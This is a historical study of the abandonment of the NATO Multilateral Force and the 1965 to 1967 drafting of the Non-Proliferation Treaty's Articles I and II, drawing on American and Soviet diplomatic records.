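Erhard tried to rescue the project but made matters worse. On 30 September 1964 he wrote to Johnson that West Germany and the United States could go ahead alone if the other allies would not agree, and then said so publicly. Johnson warned him against this a week later. Bundy wrote that the Germans had been clumsy and that Washington had "gently cooled this idea", though he admitted that the administration was content to leave other governments a little nervous by not ruling it out publicly.

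The idea of a force with only the United States and West Germany as members was damaging because it removed the other partners' vetoes. Only the American veto could then have stopped West Germany from using the missiles, and the British already doubted that this veto was permanent.

Von Hassel gave McNamara a more defensive reason for wanting the fleet. He said his government was afraid of its own people, and that some Germans would push for more if West Germany had no part in a mixed force. He also worried that the United States might turn isolationist. Other allies showed less interest. Gordon Walker told the Americans that he did not see the allies rushing to join, and Ball replied that very few things are done by acclamation. Belgium and Turkey later left the eight-nation group that had been planning the fleet in Paris, and the group stopped work in May 1965.

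### Congress and the Pentagon

Johnson would have needed Congress to approve an agreement on the fleet and to change the atomic energy law. Bundy thought in November 1964 that a mixture of liberals, guardians of atomic secrets and "neo-isolationists" would probably defeat the fleet in a free and secret Senate vote. In December he reported that he knew of "not one hardened supporter" in the Senate. Hubert Humphrey, the senator just elected vice president, told him that the Senate was strongly opposed on many grounds. Holifield had publicly opposed the fleet.

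Congress never voted on the fleet, so these are forecasts, and Bundy made the second while deliberately arguing the case against the fleet. He also thought a bargain with wide European support could win over the Senate. Other officials hoped McNamara would persuade the senators, but Bundy told Johnson that the president would have to do it himself and had better uses for his time.

Military leaders gave the fleet little support. General Lyman Lemnitzer, Norstad's successor as SACEUR, warned that it would divide the alliance, and Norstad opposed it publicly. Bundy expected the Joint Chiefs to be loyal but unenthusiastic. Selezneva writes that American military officials considered the extra missiles redundant and suggested giving the allies a part in nuclear planning instead. McNamara defended the fleet to the British in December 1964, but within six months he was proposing a planning committee.

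By 1966 Congress had moved towards a treaty. In May the Senate voted 84 to 0 for a resolution by John Pastore, a member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, that supported Johnson's efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by agreement. The vote came seventeen months after Johnson's order, so it cannot explain the order, but it showed him that a treaty would have support in the Senate. In an official history released by the State Department (2018), the account of the resolution comes directly before that of Rusk's revised treaty draft.

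Rusk circulated the draft in June. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs accepted it on the understanding that it would not change NATO's present nuclear arrangements, according to a July memorandum by Alexis Johnson of the State Department. That condition protected the bombs on German airfields but not the proposed fleet, which did not yet exist. In October the acting secretary of state, Nicholas Katzenbach, told the West German ambassador that American law limited what Washington could offer and that Congress was "not remotely thinking of changing" it.

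### Moscow's objections and those of its allies

The Soviet position was less fixed than the protests suggest. On 2 October 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the other members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing as long as a non-proliferation agreement barred West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. Alberque takes this from the Soviet message to Poland. Khrushchev seems to have thought that a West German promise not to acquire the weapons mattered more than stopping one sharing scheme.

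Władysław Gomułka, the Polish communist leader, objected strongly within a week and tried to organise resistance in the Warsaw Pact. He wanted the treaty to ban multilateral nuclear forces by name. Some of Kennedy's advisers had speculated that Moscow would tolerate the fleet because it could set up a similar force, but Gomułka told Khrushchev that such a force would not benefit the Pact. East Germany asked the Soviets to keep opposing the fleet, at least in public, for propaganda.

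The two governments had some effect. A few weeks later Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko threatened Kennedy and Rusk with "dire consequences" if West Germany gained access to nuclear weapons through the fleet. He also said the Soviet Union would sign a non-proliferation treaty if the United States dropped the fleet. The Americans turned this offer down while the fleet was still a serious project, but the two sides made essentially the same exchange in 1966.

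Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, and his critics faulted him for agreeing to seek a treaty with the Americans. Warsaw Pact governments pressed his successors to be tougher. On 15 November TASS condemned the fleet, and on 5 December Gromyko told Rusk that Moscow would regard its creation, "in whatever form", as a hostile act. Both protests came before Johnson's order. Bundy judged most of the Soviet opposition tactical, though he thought it rested on "genuine fear of Germany" and would impress liberals in many countries.

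Johnson did not mention the Soviet Union in any of the order's nine points, though he discussed Britain, France and West Germany at length, so the order gives no indication that the protests decided the matter. Bundy even thought that the lack of Soviet pressure was hurting the fleet's prospects. The Americans had developed the idea between 1960 and 1962, when Moscow was threatening West Berlin, and the allies had less reason to accept an awkward scheme once that threat had eased.

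### From the fleet to the Nuclear Planning Group

At NATO's meeting in Paris on 31 May and 1 June 1965, McNamara proposed a select committee of defence ministers on nuclear consultation. The Soviet delegation in Geneva protested that this would let West Germany help to plan the use of nuclear weapons. American officials could not tell whether the Soviets were sincere or only wanted to divide NATO. Ten ministers attended the committee's first meeting in November. Its working group on planning, with members from the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey, met in Washington in February 1966 to discuss the Soviet threat, the forces available and how a nuclear war might turn out.

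West Germany took part without giving up its claim to hardware. Before Erhard flew to Washington in December 1965, political sources expected him to propose an international nuclear force with German participation, according to Papers Past's *Erhard Warning on N.A.T.O. Break-up*. Papers Past's *Erhard on Way Home* reported that he left without a firm commitment. Johnson and Rusk did assure him that they still considered the Multilateral Force compatible with non-proliferation. That summer, the Americans had backed this position by discouraging Britain from presenting a draft treaty that would have outlawed the force.

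Kosygin and Johnson exchanged letters in January 1966, but the dispute over the fleet continued. When Washington prepared amendments to its treaty draft, Erhard wrote in February that they might rule out a future European force. Johnson wrote back twice in March to reassure him. In April, Johnson asked Rusk and McNamara for ways to give the major allies a larger part in nuclear planning. The force had been central to American policy in 1964, but the Office of the Historian's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345* records his instruction to prepare two approaches, one that assumed a "NATO Nuclear Force" and one that did not.

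British ministers were also leaning towards consultation. In May 1966 an MP complained to Wilson that the minister for disarmament had been publicly recommending consultation rather than a collective force, for the sake of a treaty (Hansard, 1966). Wilson replied that he and Erhard had not raised nuclear sharing in their talks.

William Foster, ACDA's director, was blunter on a visit to Bonn on 2 July. He told von Hassel and Foreign Minister Gerhard Schröder that American policy had not changed, but that he personally saw no sense in holding out for hardware that was becoming "ever more unobtainable". Von Hassel hinted that West Germany might give up the hardware. Three days later Erhard wrote to Johnson that the option must stay open, which suggests that his government had not settled the question.

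Erhard conceded the point to Johnson in Washington on 26 September 1966. Rusk had discussed the treaty with Gromyko in New York two days earlier, and he told Erhard that they had made no progress. As far as Erhard knew, he was giving up the hardware before the superpowers had a deal. A month later, as Erhard's coalition was collapsing, a West German disarmament envoy was still discussing joint ownership of warheads with Foster.

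By October 1966, American officials no longer expected to build a shared NATO nuclear force. One of them wrote in a paper of 3 October that there was "no great thrust at present" towards new alliance nuclear arrangements, but that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should not rule them out (National Security Archive, 1966). On 18 October, Rusk dropped this reservation. He decided to offer the Soviets wording that excluded such arrangements, and to show it to the West Germans and the other allies only once he knew that the Soviets were serious.

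The committee meanwhile became permanent. NATO's defence ministers approved recommendations for its future on 14 December 1966, according to the alliance's communiqué in Hansard. The new Nuclear Planning Group first met in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967, according to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group*. It had seven members, including West Germany, with some seats rotating, and served as a kind of executive committee for a larger body that any ally could join.

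The group gave Bonn regular access to American thinking about targets, forces and the circumstances in which NATO might use nuclear weapons, but no warheads and no vote on firing them. Bundy had told Johnson in 1964 that consultation was "an inferior way" of meeting West German wishes. In September 1966, Hughes (1966) was still asking in a State Department intelligence paper, *INR Thomas L Hughes to the Secretary*, whether such a committee could satisfy the Europeans' desire for an active role. The group's practical advantage was that Johnson could create it without new ships, a change in American law or French consent.

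### How far each explanation goes

The records of 1964 suggest that Johnson stopped pushing for the force mainly because of alliance politics. Britain wanted a different force, France wanted none, and the West German government's eagerness worried the rest. Bundy put these problems first in November, and Johnson addressed them in his order. Domestic politics explains why Johnson did not try harder to overcome them. He could have spent months persuading the Senate to accept a fleet that most of the allies did not want, but Bundy warned him plainly in a December memorandum of the political damage this might do.

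The wish for a treaty explains the events of 1964 less well. Johnson's order said that any force had to strengthen the policy against spreading nuclear weapons, but he presented the fleet as a way of serving that policy and saw no need to choose between them. The treaty explains much better why Washington gave up the option in the autumn of 1966, a change the ACDA paper ties directly to the Soviet talks.

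Moscow still had reason to want the MLF ruled out. In his second memorandum, Bundy had pointed out that the United States could "go right back to the MLF", or to more drastic measures, if the Cold War heated up again. A treaty barring the transfer of nuclear weapons to any recipient would prevent a return to the MLF, even if a later West German government and a later president both wanted one.

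## How Articles I and II were drafted, 1965 to 1966

When the United States submitted its first draft of the treaty to the Geneva committee in August 1965, it had already stopped pressing its allies to build a shared fleet. The draft still allowed one, and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to forbid it. The United States wanted to keep its bombs on allied airfields and to keep NATO's new committee for nuclear planning. The negotiators took until December 1966 to agree on wording that forbade the fleet but allowed the bombs and the committee.

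Alberque and Selezneva record how the central promise of the nuclear states, in Article I, changed along the way:

| Text | What the nuclear states would promise |
|---|---|
| American draft, 17 August 1965 | No transfer of weapons "into the national control" of a non-nuclear state, directly or through an alliance. No step that would increase the number of states or organizations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons" |
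| Soviet draft, 24 September 1965 | No transfer into the ownership or control of non-nuclear states or groups of them. No "right to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons". No transfer to their soldiers, even under alliance command |
| American amendments, 21 March 1966 | Wider bans on manufacture, testing and acquisition, including within an alliance |
| Working-group text, 30 September 1966 | No transfer of weapons, or control over them, to a non-nuclear state "either individually or collectively with other members of a military alliance" |
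| Agreed text, December 1966 | No transfer of weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever" |

The text governments signed in 1968 also covers "other nuclear explosive devices" and transfers made "directly, or indirectly". The nuclear states promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear state to acquire such weapons. Article II sets matching duties for non-nuclear states, which may not receive weapons or control over them "from any transferor whatsoever".

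### "National control" and "participate in"

The United States had already set out its position before the first draft, in April 1963, when Rusk discussed a treaty of only three articles with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. According to an accompanying paper, NATO or the Warsaw Pact could still create a multilateral nuclear force or consult about nuclear weapons under the treaty. Alberque writes that Dobrynin rejected any such force but did not object to NATO's existing nuclear arrangements.

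The draft of August 1965 protected the same option with the phrase "national control". It restricted who could fire a weapon but placed few limits on who could own one. The United States could not have given a warhead to West Germany, but it could have given one to a fleet that West Germany partly owned, because no single nation would have controlled the fleet. The clause about independent power also allowed this, as long as the fleet could fire only with American consent. If a later president had given up the American veto, the fleet would have become a new organization with independent power, which the draft would have forbidden.

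Soviet delegates objected that the draft had a loophole big enough for "a whole multilateral fleet equipped with hundreds of nuclear-tipped missiles", as Selezneva quotes them. Their own draft, five weeks later, would have banned the fleet with or without an American veto, because its members would have participated in owning the weapons. The phrase "participate in" covered much more than the fleet. The Soviet draft also forbade transferring control over the "emplacement and use" of nuclear weapons to soldiers of non-nuclear states, even if an alliance commanded them. This came close to describing the West German pilots who stood ready to fly American bombs under NATO's plans.

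It was unclear whether Moscow meant the draft to reach that far. Its explanatory memorandum mentioned the Multilateral Force and the Atlantic Nuclear Force but not NATO's existing arrangements or its plans for consultation. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff told Bundy in October 1965 that he would read the Soviet wording as a ban on the existing arrangements unless there was a clear understanding to the contrary. He also thought the Soviets might eventually drop this wording if the United States gave up the Multilateral Force, which is roughly what happened a year later. Also in October 1965, Rusk asked Dobrynin whether the draft was aimed at the existing arrangements, and Dobrynin answered that it was aimed only at proliferation. His answer did little to clarify the question, because the two governments disagreed about what counted as proliferation.

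The American and Soviet delegations took the argument to the UN General Assembly in the autumn of 1965. The Americans proposed a resolution that called for quick agreement in Geneva. The Soviets proposed one that would have banned any non-nuclear state from sharing in the ownership, possession, control, emplacement or use of nuclear weapons. The Assembly's First Committee set both aside in favour of a text from the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee. The Assembly adopted it as Resolution 2028 on 19 November, by 93 votes to none with five abstentions. The resolution required a treaty without "any loop-holes which might permit nuclear or non-nuclear Powers to proliferate" nuclear weapons in any form.

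The United States voted for the resolution because it considered NATO's arrangements compatible with its terms. In December, Rusk quoted the resolution's phrase about loopholes to Dobrynin to argue for a quick agreement on wording. On the same day, Gromyko denounced attempts to "camouflage the FRG's [West Germany's] accession to nuclear weapons" by setting up a committee. Premier Kosygin quoted the phrase about loopholes to President Johnson in January 1966 and asked what NATO was planning.

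Johnson replied that proliferation occurred when a non-nuclear country acquired a national nuclear capability, or could fire nuclear weapons without the explicit agreement of an existing nuclear power. By this test the Multilateral Force was not proliferation, since the United States would have kept its veto. Johnson also told the Geneva committee, in a message that Selezneva quotes, that he was ready to rule out transfers "through third countries or groups of countries". This sounded like the Soviet draft but conceded less. Johnson was willing to bar an alliance from passing warheads on to West Germany, but he had not mentioned an alliance that owned the warheads itself.

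The American amendments of March 1966 did not settle the dispute either, because Moscow still wanted an explicit ban on transfers into the control of "any group of states". But its view of the existing arrangements was softening. According to Alberque, Dobrynin told Foster, ACDA's director, in June that the Soviet Union was not concerned about the present arrangements or fuller consultation within NATO.

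Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, suggested a new starting point that summer. According to a summary of the papers that Johnson sent to Rusk in July, Fisher modeled the treaty on the Atomic Energy Act's ban on the "transfer of atomic weapons to any other country". If the treaty used the same term, the American government could defend the two-key arrangement as it already did under the act, by arguing that the bomb stayed in American custody. Moscow would also get a stricter ban than one based on "national control", since the act forbade a transfer even if the president kept a veto over firing.

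### Rusk and Gromyko on 22 September

At the end of August 1966, Foster advised Rusk that President Johnson should tell Chancellor Erhard that the shared fleet was finished, and that Washington should then tell the Soviets. Johnson was thinking more about the American veto over firing nuclear weapons. He wanted Rusk to ask Gromyko whether Moscow would sign a treaty if the United States guaranteed never to give up that veto under any form of Western nuclear organization.

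Rusk met Gromyko at the Waldorf Towers in New York on 22 September, during the opening of the General Assembly. According to the State Department's record, Rusk promised repeatedly that American weapons would be fired only on the president's orders. Gromyko answered that this "was not the question here". He wanted the treaty to ban both direct transfers to a non-nuclear country and indirect transfers through an alliance. A government can own part of a weapon that it cannot fire alone, so the guarantee Johnson had in mind did not meet the Soviet objection.

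The two governments recorded Rusk's reply differently. In the American record, he said that if he had understood the question about transfer correctly, his answer was "an unqualified yes". *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), the Soviet summary of the talks, does not report a yes. It says that Rusk had still not fully answered and that Gromyko had to ask again. Gromyko then asked whether the plans for a multilateral fleet still existed. According to the Soviet summary, Rusk said he did not know either, a remark missing from the American record. The summary also reports a statement Rusk wanted kept off the record, that NATO and the United States had their own reasons for never letting West Germany use nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union wanted.

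Each document was secret and written for its own government's officials, not as propaganda. The Russian foreign ministry published the Soviet one in 2020, in a collection about its part in the treaty. The two differ mostly in emphasis. Rusk thought he had conceded the principle, but Gromyko took it as another general promise.

Rusk blamed the deadlock on the "theology" that had grown up around words such as "ownership", "control" and "access". Gromyko thought the problem went beyond wording. According to the Soviet account, he argued that a ship with nuclear weapons gave West Germany access to them even if its crew also included Americans and Britons. The two ministers agreed that Foster and Alexei Roshchin, the chief Soviet delegate in Geneva, should look for new wording before the ministers' next meeting two days later.

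On 23 September the Soviet delegation gave the General Assembly a declaration accusing the United States of leaving loopholes for West Germany. Alberque writes that the Americans felt betrayed and that Rusk reacted sharply when he next met Gromyko. Neither government's record of that meeting mentions the declaration, and in both records the ministers begin by saying that their positions have moved closer.

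### Three ways to name the recipient

By the evening of 24 September, when Gromyko gave Rusk dinner at the Soviet mission, the negotiators had already removed two of the disputed terms. The American phrase "right to fire" needed an exception for the president's orders, and the Soviet term "access" had caused difficulties of its own. They had also added "control over" nuclear weapons to the ban at the Soviet side's suggestion. According to the State Department's record, they had three alternative drafts of Article I, which differed mainly in how they described the forbidden recipient:

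- **Through alliances.** This version, to which both sides had contributed, banned transfers to non-nuclear states "through military alliances or groups of states". It would have stopped NATO from handing a warhead to West Germany, but arguably not from owning one itself.
- **To alliances.** The Soviet negotiators wanted to ban transfers to alliances and groups of states as such. This would plainly have outlawed a NATO fleet with its own warheads.
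- **To "any recipient whatsoever".** This version did not specify who the recipient might be, so it could cover an alliance without mentioning one.

Foster acknowledged that the explicit ban on transfers to alliances was consistent with American law, which his government did not intend to change, but he objected that the ban would be "politically unwise" at that moment. According to the Soviet account, he added that it would "rub salt in the wound", since it openly banned the multilateral and Atlantic forces. Chancellor Erhard was due to see Johnson in Washington two days later, and the Soviet officials suspected that the visit explained Rusk's caution. Foster preferred the version with "any recipient whatsoever", which he thought "answered everything".

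Gromyko objected that it could be read as a ban on a transfer to oneself, and said he did not want to sign a treaty with two possible interpretations. He also complained, at one point using three teacups to illustrate, that all the American versions treated an alliance as something that passed weapons on and left out the possibility that its members would own them together.

Selezneva credits Gromyko with proposing the phrase "any recipient whatsoever" as a concession, after the Americans had refused to go further. The records of the dinner do not support the idea that the phrase originated with him. In the American record, Foster defends the phrase and Gromyko rejects it. In the Soviet record, Foster suggests "whomsoever" and explains that the word could include alliances. Gromyko may have returned to the phrase later in the autumn, when he wanted an agreement.

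Rusk tried to narrow the dispute to what he called the physical weapons. The United States would not transfer them, help anyone build them, or let anyone else decide to fire its own. He thought this settled 99 percent of the problem, and that the remaining one percent included a few awkward cases, such as an ally that helped pay for the American weapons on its territory. Gromyko answered that political relations within an alliance were a separate matter.

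Rusk also asked Gromyko whether the United States' existing assignment of three Polaris submarines to NATO would violate the treaty. Gromyko said he did not know and asked Rusk the same question. He added that it was too early to discuss existing arrangements. He did not approve the assignment, but his answer showed that he was not making the submarines' withdrawal a condition of the treaty.

### What the working group traded

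Six diplomats then drafted the text: Foster, Samuel De Palma and George Bunn for the United States, and Roshchin, Roland Timerbaev and Vladimir Shustov for the Soviet Union. They had a draft ready for their governments by 30 September. Alberque's account of the bargaining and the two governments' records show what each side gave up.

The Soviet negotiators dropped:

- "participate in", which might have banned the two-key arrangement and the planning committee
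- "access", which might have covered mixed crews and allied soldiers who handled the weapons
- a ban on giving allies information about how to use the weapons, which would have affected training
- "emplacement", which would have affected the storage of American weapons on allied territory

The American negotiators dropped:

- "national control", which had limited the ban to weapons in the hands of a single country
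- the "right to fire" as the test of whether proliferation had taken place
- the option of a NATO force that owned its own warheads

Bunn later described the exchange in much the same way, saying that the Americans had removed language that threatened NATO's consultations and the two-key arrangement, and the Soviets had won a ban on transfers through a group of states.

The text of 30 September was not yet an agreement. Two days earlier, Roshchin had told Foster that the two sides had reached a common understanding on the main article, but that the Soviet side had not got all it wanted and "was not really satisfied". The Soviet summary still describes the main issue as open on 3 October. Soviet negotiators were demanding a clear ban on transfers into the "collective control" of alliances, and Foster had gone to Washington for instructions.

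Johnson's advisers reviewed the text at Camp David on 1 October. Alberque writes that they were unsure it protected every American interest. Its reference to members of a military alliance was an obvious problem, because Foster had just warned Gromyko that naming alliances would be politically damaging. Selezneva writes that Johnson and his advisers almost immediately rejected the alternative that named alliances. She adds that officials concerned with Germany wanted to preserve some kind of multilateral force.

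*The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* reports that Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, told Gromyko on 3 October that there were too many cooks in Washington. But Goldberg said Johnson would never recommend changing the law that left decisions on the use of nuclear weapons to the president alone. Rusk had told Gromyko that the United States would co-sponsor a Soviet resolution at the UN against actions that might hinder a non-proliferation agreement. Gromyko took this as a sign that the Americans were ready to abandon the multilateral force.

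### From Rusk's paragraph to the December text

Gromyko saw Johnson in Washington on 10 October and then had dinner with Rusk. He told reporters that both sides seemed to be "striving to reach an agreement", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Gromyko, Johnson Talk On A-Spread*. At dinner, Rusk asked about consultation within NATO. Alberque writes that Gromyko again said the treaty should not ban it, but reserved the right to raise the subject separately with the United States. Rusk assured him that West Germany would never be able to fire a nuclear weapon without American consent. Gromyko was willing to accept that this was Washington's intention, but reserved judgement on the intentions of others.

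On 15 October Rusk gave Johnson a new text of Article I. Alberque calls it a joint draft with the Soviets, but a telephone recording from the next day suggests it was an American counter-offer. In the Miller Center's *A Paragraph on Nonproliferation* (1966), McNamara tells Johnson that Rusk drafted the language himself and that it is not what Gromyko proposed. McNamara thought there was a reasonable chance that the Soviets would accept it or ask for a minor change. Johnson was more pessimistic, and reportedly said there was "not one chance in a hundred" that they would accept it. McNamara also expected the West Germans to grumble and believed that Robert Bowie, who had proposed the original fleet in 1960, opposed the text.

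Rusk was more hopeful than Johnson. Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, recorded Rusk saying in *Notes on Washington Trip* (Cleveland, 1966) that the Soviets should have no real difficulty with a treaty built on "two self-denying provisions", under which the nuclear states would not transfer weapons to non-nuclear states and would not relinquish control. On 19 October Cleveland told the allies about Gromyko's assurances on nuclear planning and promised that Washington would consult them before it agreed to anything.

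Foster and Dobrynin resumed the talks on 9 November, and by December the two sides had agreed on everything except the safeguards provisions. The Soviets accepted "any recipient whatsoever" after all. Selezneva suggests that one reason was Foster's warning that the United States would refuse to sign if Moscow kept trying to write a ban on nuclear sharing into the treaty. The phrase also gave Moscow most of what it had asked for in September, since an alliance is a recipient even if the treaty does not name it.

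Rusk showed the text to the foreign ministers of Britain, Canada, France, Italy and West Germany during NATO's meeting in Paris in mid-December. It became public only on 24 August 1967, when the American and Soviet co-chairmen submitted the draft treaty in Geneva. The State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* confirms that date.

### Silence on what is allowed, and on delivery vehicles

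Two drafting choices let the superpowers agree while they still disagreed about NATO.

The treaty lists only what it forbids. Gromyko insisted on this at the dinner of 24 September, when Rusk raised consultation among allies, and both governments' records report his answer in almost the same terms. The Americans could therefore treat anything the treaty did not prohibit as permitted. They did not need a clause approving the planning committee or the bombs in West Germany. Moscow would have found such a clause hard to sign and even harder to defend in Warsaw and East Berlin. Without it, the Soviets did not have to publicly accept these arrangements.

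This was hard to reconcile with Gromyko's other demand, which he had made repeatedly, that the treaty leave no room for two interpretations, because the people who had negotiated it would go home and could not settle disputes afterwards. The final text is fairly precise about transfers, but it does not define "transfer" or "control", and it does not mention storage, training or planning. These omissions later gave the two sides much to dispute.

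At least on the American reading, the treaty also does not cover the aircraft, missiles or ships that carry warheads, because its ban applies only to nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices. An ally could therefore buy a bomber designed for nuclear bombs and train its crews to fly it.

Alberque presents this as a Soviet concession of 24 September but cites the record of the meeting on 10 October. In the State Department's record of the September dinner, the ministers speak only of the physical weapons and do not say whether a missile counts as part of one. Rusk pointed out that the Soviet Union's own allies had received vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. Gromyko answered that his country was taking no steps that led to proliferation. Both superpowers had armed their allies in this way, so neither had much reason to ban it. Foster told West German officials in January 1967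 that allies could own delivery vehicles and train with them, as long as they did not have real warheads.

### Four arrangements under the final text

When Rusk gave Johnson his draft on 15 October, he added five assurances about its effects. A memorandum by John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, records them. The text would not:

1. disturb existing arrangements
2. affect NATO's decision to go to war or the creation of a NATO committee for nuclear planning
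3. prevent the United States from assigning more Polaris missiles or other weapons to NATO
4. rule out a multilateral body to which non-nuclear states belonged and contributed, provided that it did not own the warheads
5. bar a federated European state from succeeding to the nuclear status of one of its members

Succession by a European state raises problems of its own. The other assurances are easier to judge by comparing what the main phrases would have meant for four arrangements:

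| | "National control" (American, 1965) | "Participate in" (Soviet, 1965) | "Any recipient whatsoever" (final text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning committee | Allowed | Doubtful | Allowed |
| Two-key bomb | Allowed | Banned, if read literally | Allowed in peacetime, on the American reading |
| Fleet that does not own its warheads | Allowed | Banned | Allowed, on the American reading |
| Fleet that owns its warheads | Allowed while the United States keeps its veto | Banned | Banned |

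The planning committee is the simplest case because its members receive information and discuss targets but don't receive weapons or the power to fire them. If NATO let the committee order the use of American weapons over the president's objection, the ban on transferring control would apply.

In the American view, the United States has not transferred a two-key bomb that it guards on a West German airfield in peacetime. But when the president releases the bomb and the West German unit takes it over, that is a transfer in the ordinary sense of the word, and Articles I and II contain no exception for war.

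The Americans held that the treaty would no longer apply if war came. Rusk told Gromyko on 24 September that in that case "all bets were off". Gromyko called this a political consideration and moved on. Near the end of the conversation Rusk listed war among the subjects they had excluded, and the American record shows no objection. The Soviet summary does not mention the exclusion, possibly because it is a shortened account. Alberque treats the point as agreed, but the evidence for this is weaker than for consultation, where the Soviet record confirms what Gromyko said.

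The Multilateral Force in the American outline of 1963 would clearly have violated the final text of the treaty. The United States would have handed its warheads to a force jointly owned by all the partners, and that force would have counted as a recipient under the treaty. A veto for the president would not have made the force compliant, because the treaty bans the transfer of weapons as well as control over them. Article II would also have barred West Germany from receiving its share.

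A fleet could avoid this problem if the allies bought the ships and missiles while the United States kept the warheads. Rusk's fourth assurance preserved this option. But in 1963 Kennedy's officials had advised against this version of the fleet, which would have had American custodians on every ship, because they thought it would not appeal to the allies.

Another of Alberque's findings, that the two sides agreed in New York to prohibit "anything resembling the MLF and ANF proposals", is harder to reconcile with the assurance. It is right about the Multilateral Force if that force's essential feature was joint ownership of the warheads, but too broad if the term includes any ship with a mixed crew. It is also too broad for the Atlantic Nuclear Force, most of which would have been submarines and bombers that Britain and the United States assigned to NATO. Neither government would have had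 to give its warheads to anyone else, and Rusk's third assurance expressly protected such assignments by the United States. Only the jointly owned part for the non-nuclear allies would have conflicted with the agreed terms, and only if it had owned its warheads.

The two statements also date from different times. The claim about a general prohibition rests on a paper by Fisher of 30 September, which dealt with the working group's text. Two weeks later, Rusk gave Johnson his assurances about a paragraph that Rusk had written himself. Nothing in either government's record of the September talks suggests that the Americans told Gromyko a multilateral body might still be possible. On 24 September, Gromyko said that if the United States intended to create a joint force, it should say so now. Rusk replied that it had no intention of giving nuclear weapons to non-nuclear states, directly or through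 their membership in alliances. His answer was clear about the warheads, but it did not rule out a joint force that left them in American hands.

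## The treaty and a future European nuclear force

The last of the five assurances that Rusk gave Johnson in October 1966 was that if Britain or France one day merged with its neighbours into a federal European state, the treaty would not prevent that state from keeping the British or French nuclear weapons. Diplomats called this possibility the European option. Heinrich Knappstein, the West German ambassador in Washington, told American officials on 13 January 1967 that it was his government's most important question about the treaty, according to the State Department's *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967).

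### Who wanted the option and who objected

Once the joint fleet was gone, West Germans could share in owning nuclear weapons only through federation. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (Malin, 1967), a State Department background paper, traced Bonn's difficulties with the treaty to an unspoken reluctance to give up such weapons permanently while the Soviet Union still blocked German reunification. Many Christian Democrats, the party of the new chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, had seen the fleet as a way to regain international standing. They felt the treaty closed that route and every similar one short of complete federation. This was an American official's reading of German motives, but it fits how persistently Bonn asked about the point.

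In Geneva in June 1966, the Italian delegate, Ambassador Cavalletti, wanted the American draft treaty to distinguish an "alliance" from a "federation" with "defense under a unified government", according to the official history released by the State Department. He later agreed in private not to press the amendment.

Alberque writes that Jean Monnet and other campaigners for a united Europe expected it to take over the British and French nuclear arsenals in time. France was offering its own version, with the French nuclear force at the centre. If the treaty had barred a united Europe from taking over these arsenals, a federal Europe that included France would have had to scrap the French weapons or leave the treaty.

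In June 1966, Soviet negotiators objected to nuclear status for any European federation. Their reason was probably the same as for the fleet, since West Germans would have been a large share of the new state's voters and soldiers. Dobrynin also asked Foster whether a European state could gain the right to launch American weapons. (Alberque dates the question to September, but the memorandum he cites is from 9 June.) Foster answered that the United States would never give up its veto over its own weapons, which left open what might happen to British and French weapons.

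### How the option narrowed after 1965

The American draft still under discussion in mid-1966 would have allowed a European nuclear force even if its members had not formed a single state. It forbade any increase in "the total number of States or associations of States having control of nuclear weapons". A European association could therefore have become a nuclear power if Britain or France had handed over its whole arsenal, because the total would have stayed the same. The association's members could have decided by majority vote when to fire.

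The British government opposed a European force that worked by majority vote. Its draft treaty of June 1965 required that an existing nuclear power keep a veto. According to Baylis in *The UK and the Origins of Non-Proliferation Treaty*, this was largely why Washington did not support the draft. The British did not present it in Geneva, but in July the foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, wrote to Rusk that the two governments had "a real difference of view" on the European option.

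Few other allies wanted a majority-vote force either. An American brief for officials, *Questions Most Likely to be Asked* (1967), puts the number at at most two, West Germany and possibly Italy, and adds that the Italians dropped the idea in 1966 for the sake of a treaty.

American officials narrowed the option of a European nuclear force in 1966. Foster advised Rusk in August that such a force would probably come only with a "true political federation involving one of the existing nuclear powers". A month later his deputy, Fisher, concluded that the draft treaty would let a federation inherit nuclear weapons but ban their transfer to a "partial defense community". Johnson had set a similar condition in 1964, when he asked for full political unity and a central authority able to decide on the use of the weapons.

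### The answer of April 1967

Early in 1967 American officials reduced a list of twelve West German questions about the treaty to four. They gave the answers to the NATO allies on 4 April and to the Soviet delegation in Geneva on 28 April. The fourth question was whether the draft would prohibit the unification of Europe if one of the uniting states had nuclear weapons. The answer, which Alberque reprints, made four points:

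- The treaty does not deal with European unity, and it would not bar a new federated European state from succeeding to the nuclear status of "one of its former components".
- The new state would have to control all of its external security functions, including defence and all foreign policy matters relating to external security.
- It would not have to be so centralized that it took over every function of government.
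- The treaty would still bar the transfer of nuclear weapons, including ownership of them, or of control over them to any recipient, "including a multilateral entity".

The allies debated this answer extensively before they approved the document. Under its strict condition on defence, a federation could leave schools and police to its members, but France could not keep its own army or its own policy towards the Soviet Union while a European government took charge of French warheads.

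The answer also made Britain and France the only countries through which a united Europe could inherit nuclear weapons. American officials expected allies to worry about this, and in their brief of March 1967 they denied that the treaty gave France any bargaining power beyond what its location, economy and weapons already gave it. This was true of the treaty's wording, but a West German government that hoped for a European deterrent would now need Britain or France to agree to a merger.

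### Why inheritance is not a transfer

Article I forbids transfers of nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever". In January 1967, Knappstein saw the difficulty this posed for a united Europe. The Soviet Union considered a united Europe to be a new entity, different from the countries that formed it. If a united Europe received British or French weapons, the Soviet Union could therefore call it a recipient.

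Foster replied with a legal note his side had prepared. In the American view, a federated state automatically takes over its members' nuclear weapons when it comes into being. A state that did not take them over could not properly be called a new federated state. Automatic succession is not a transfer, because nobody hands the weapons over.

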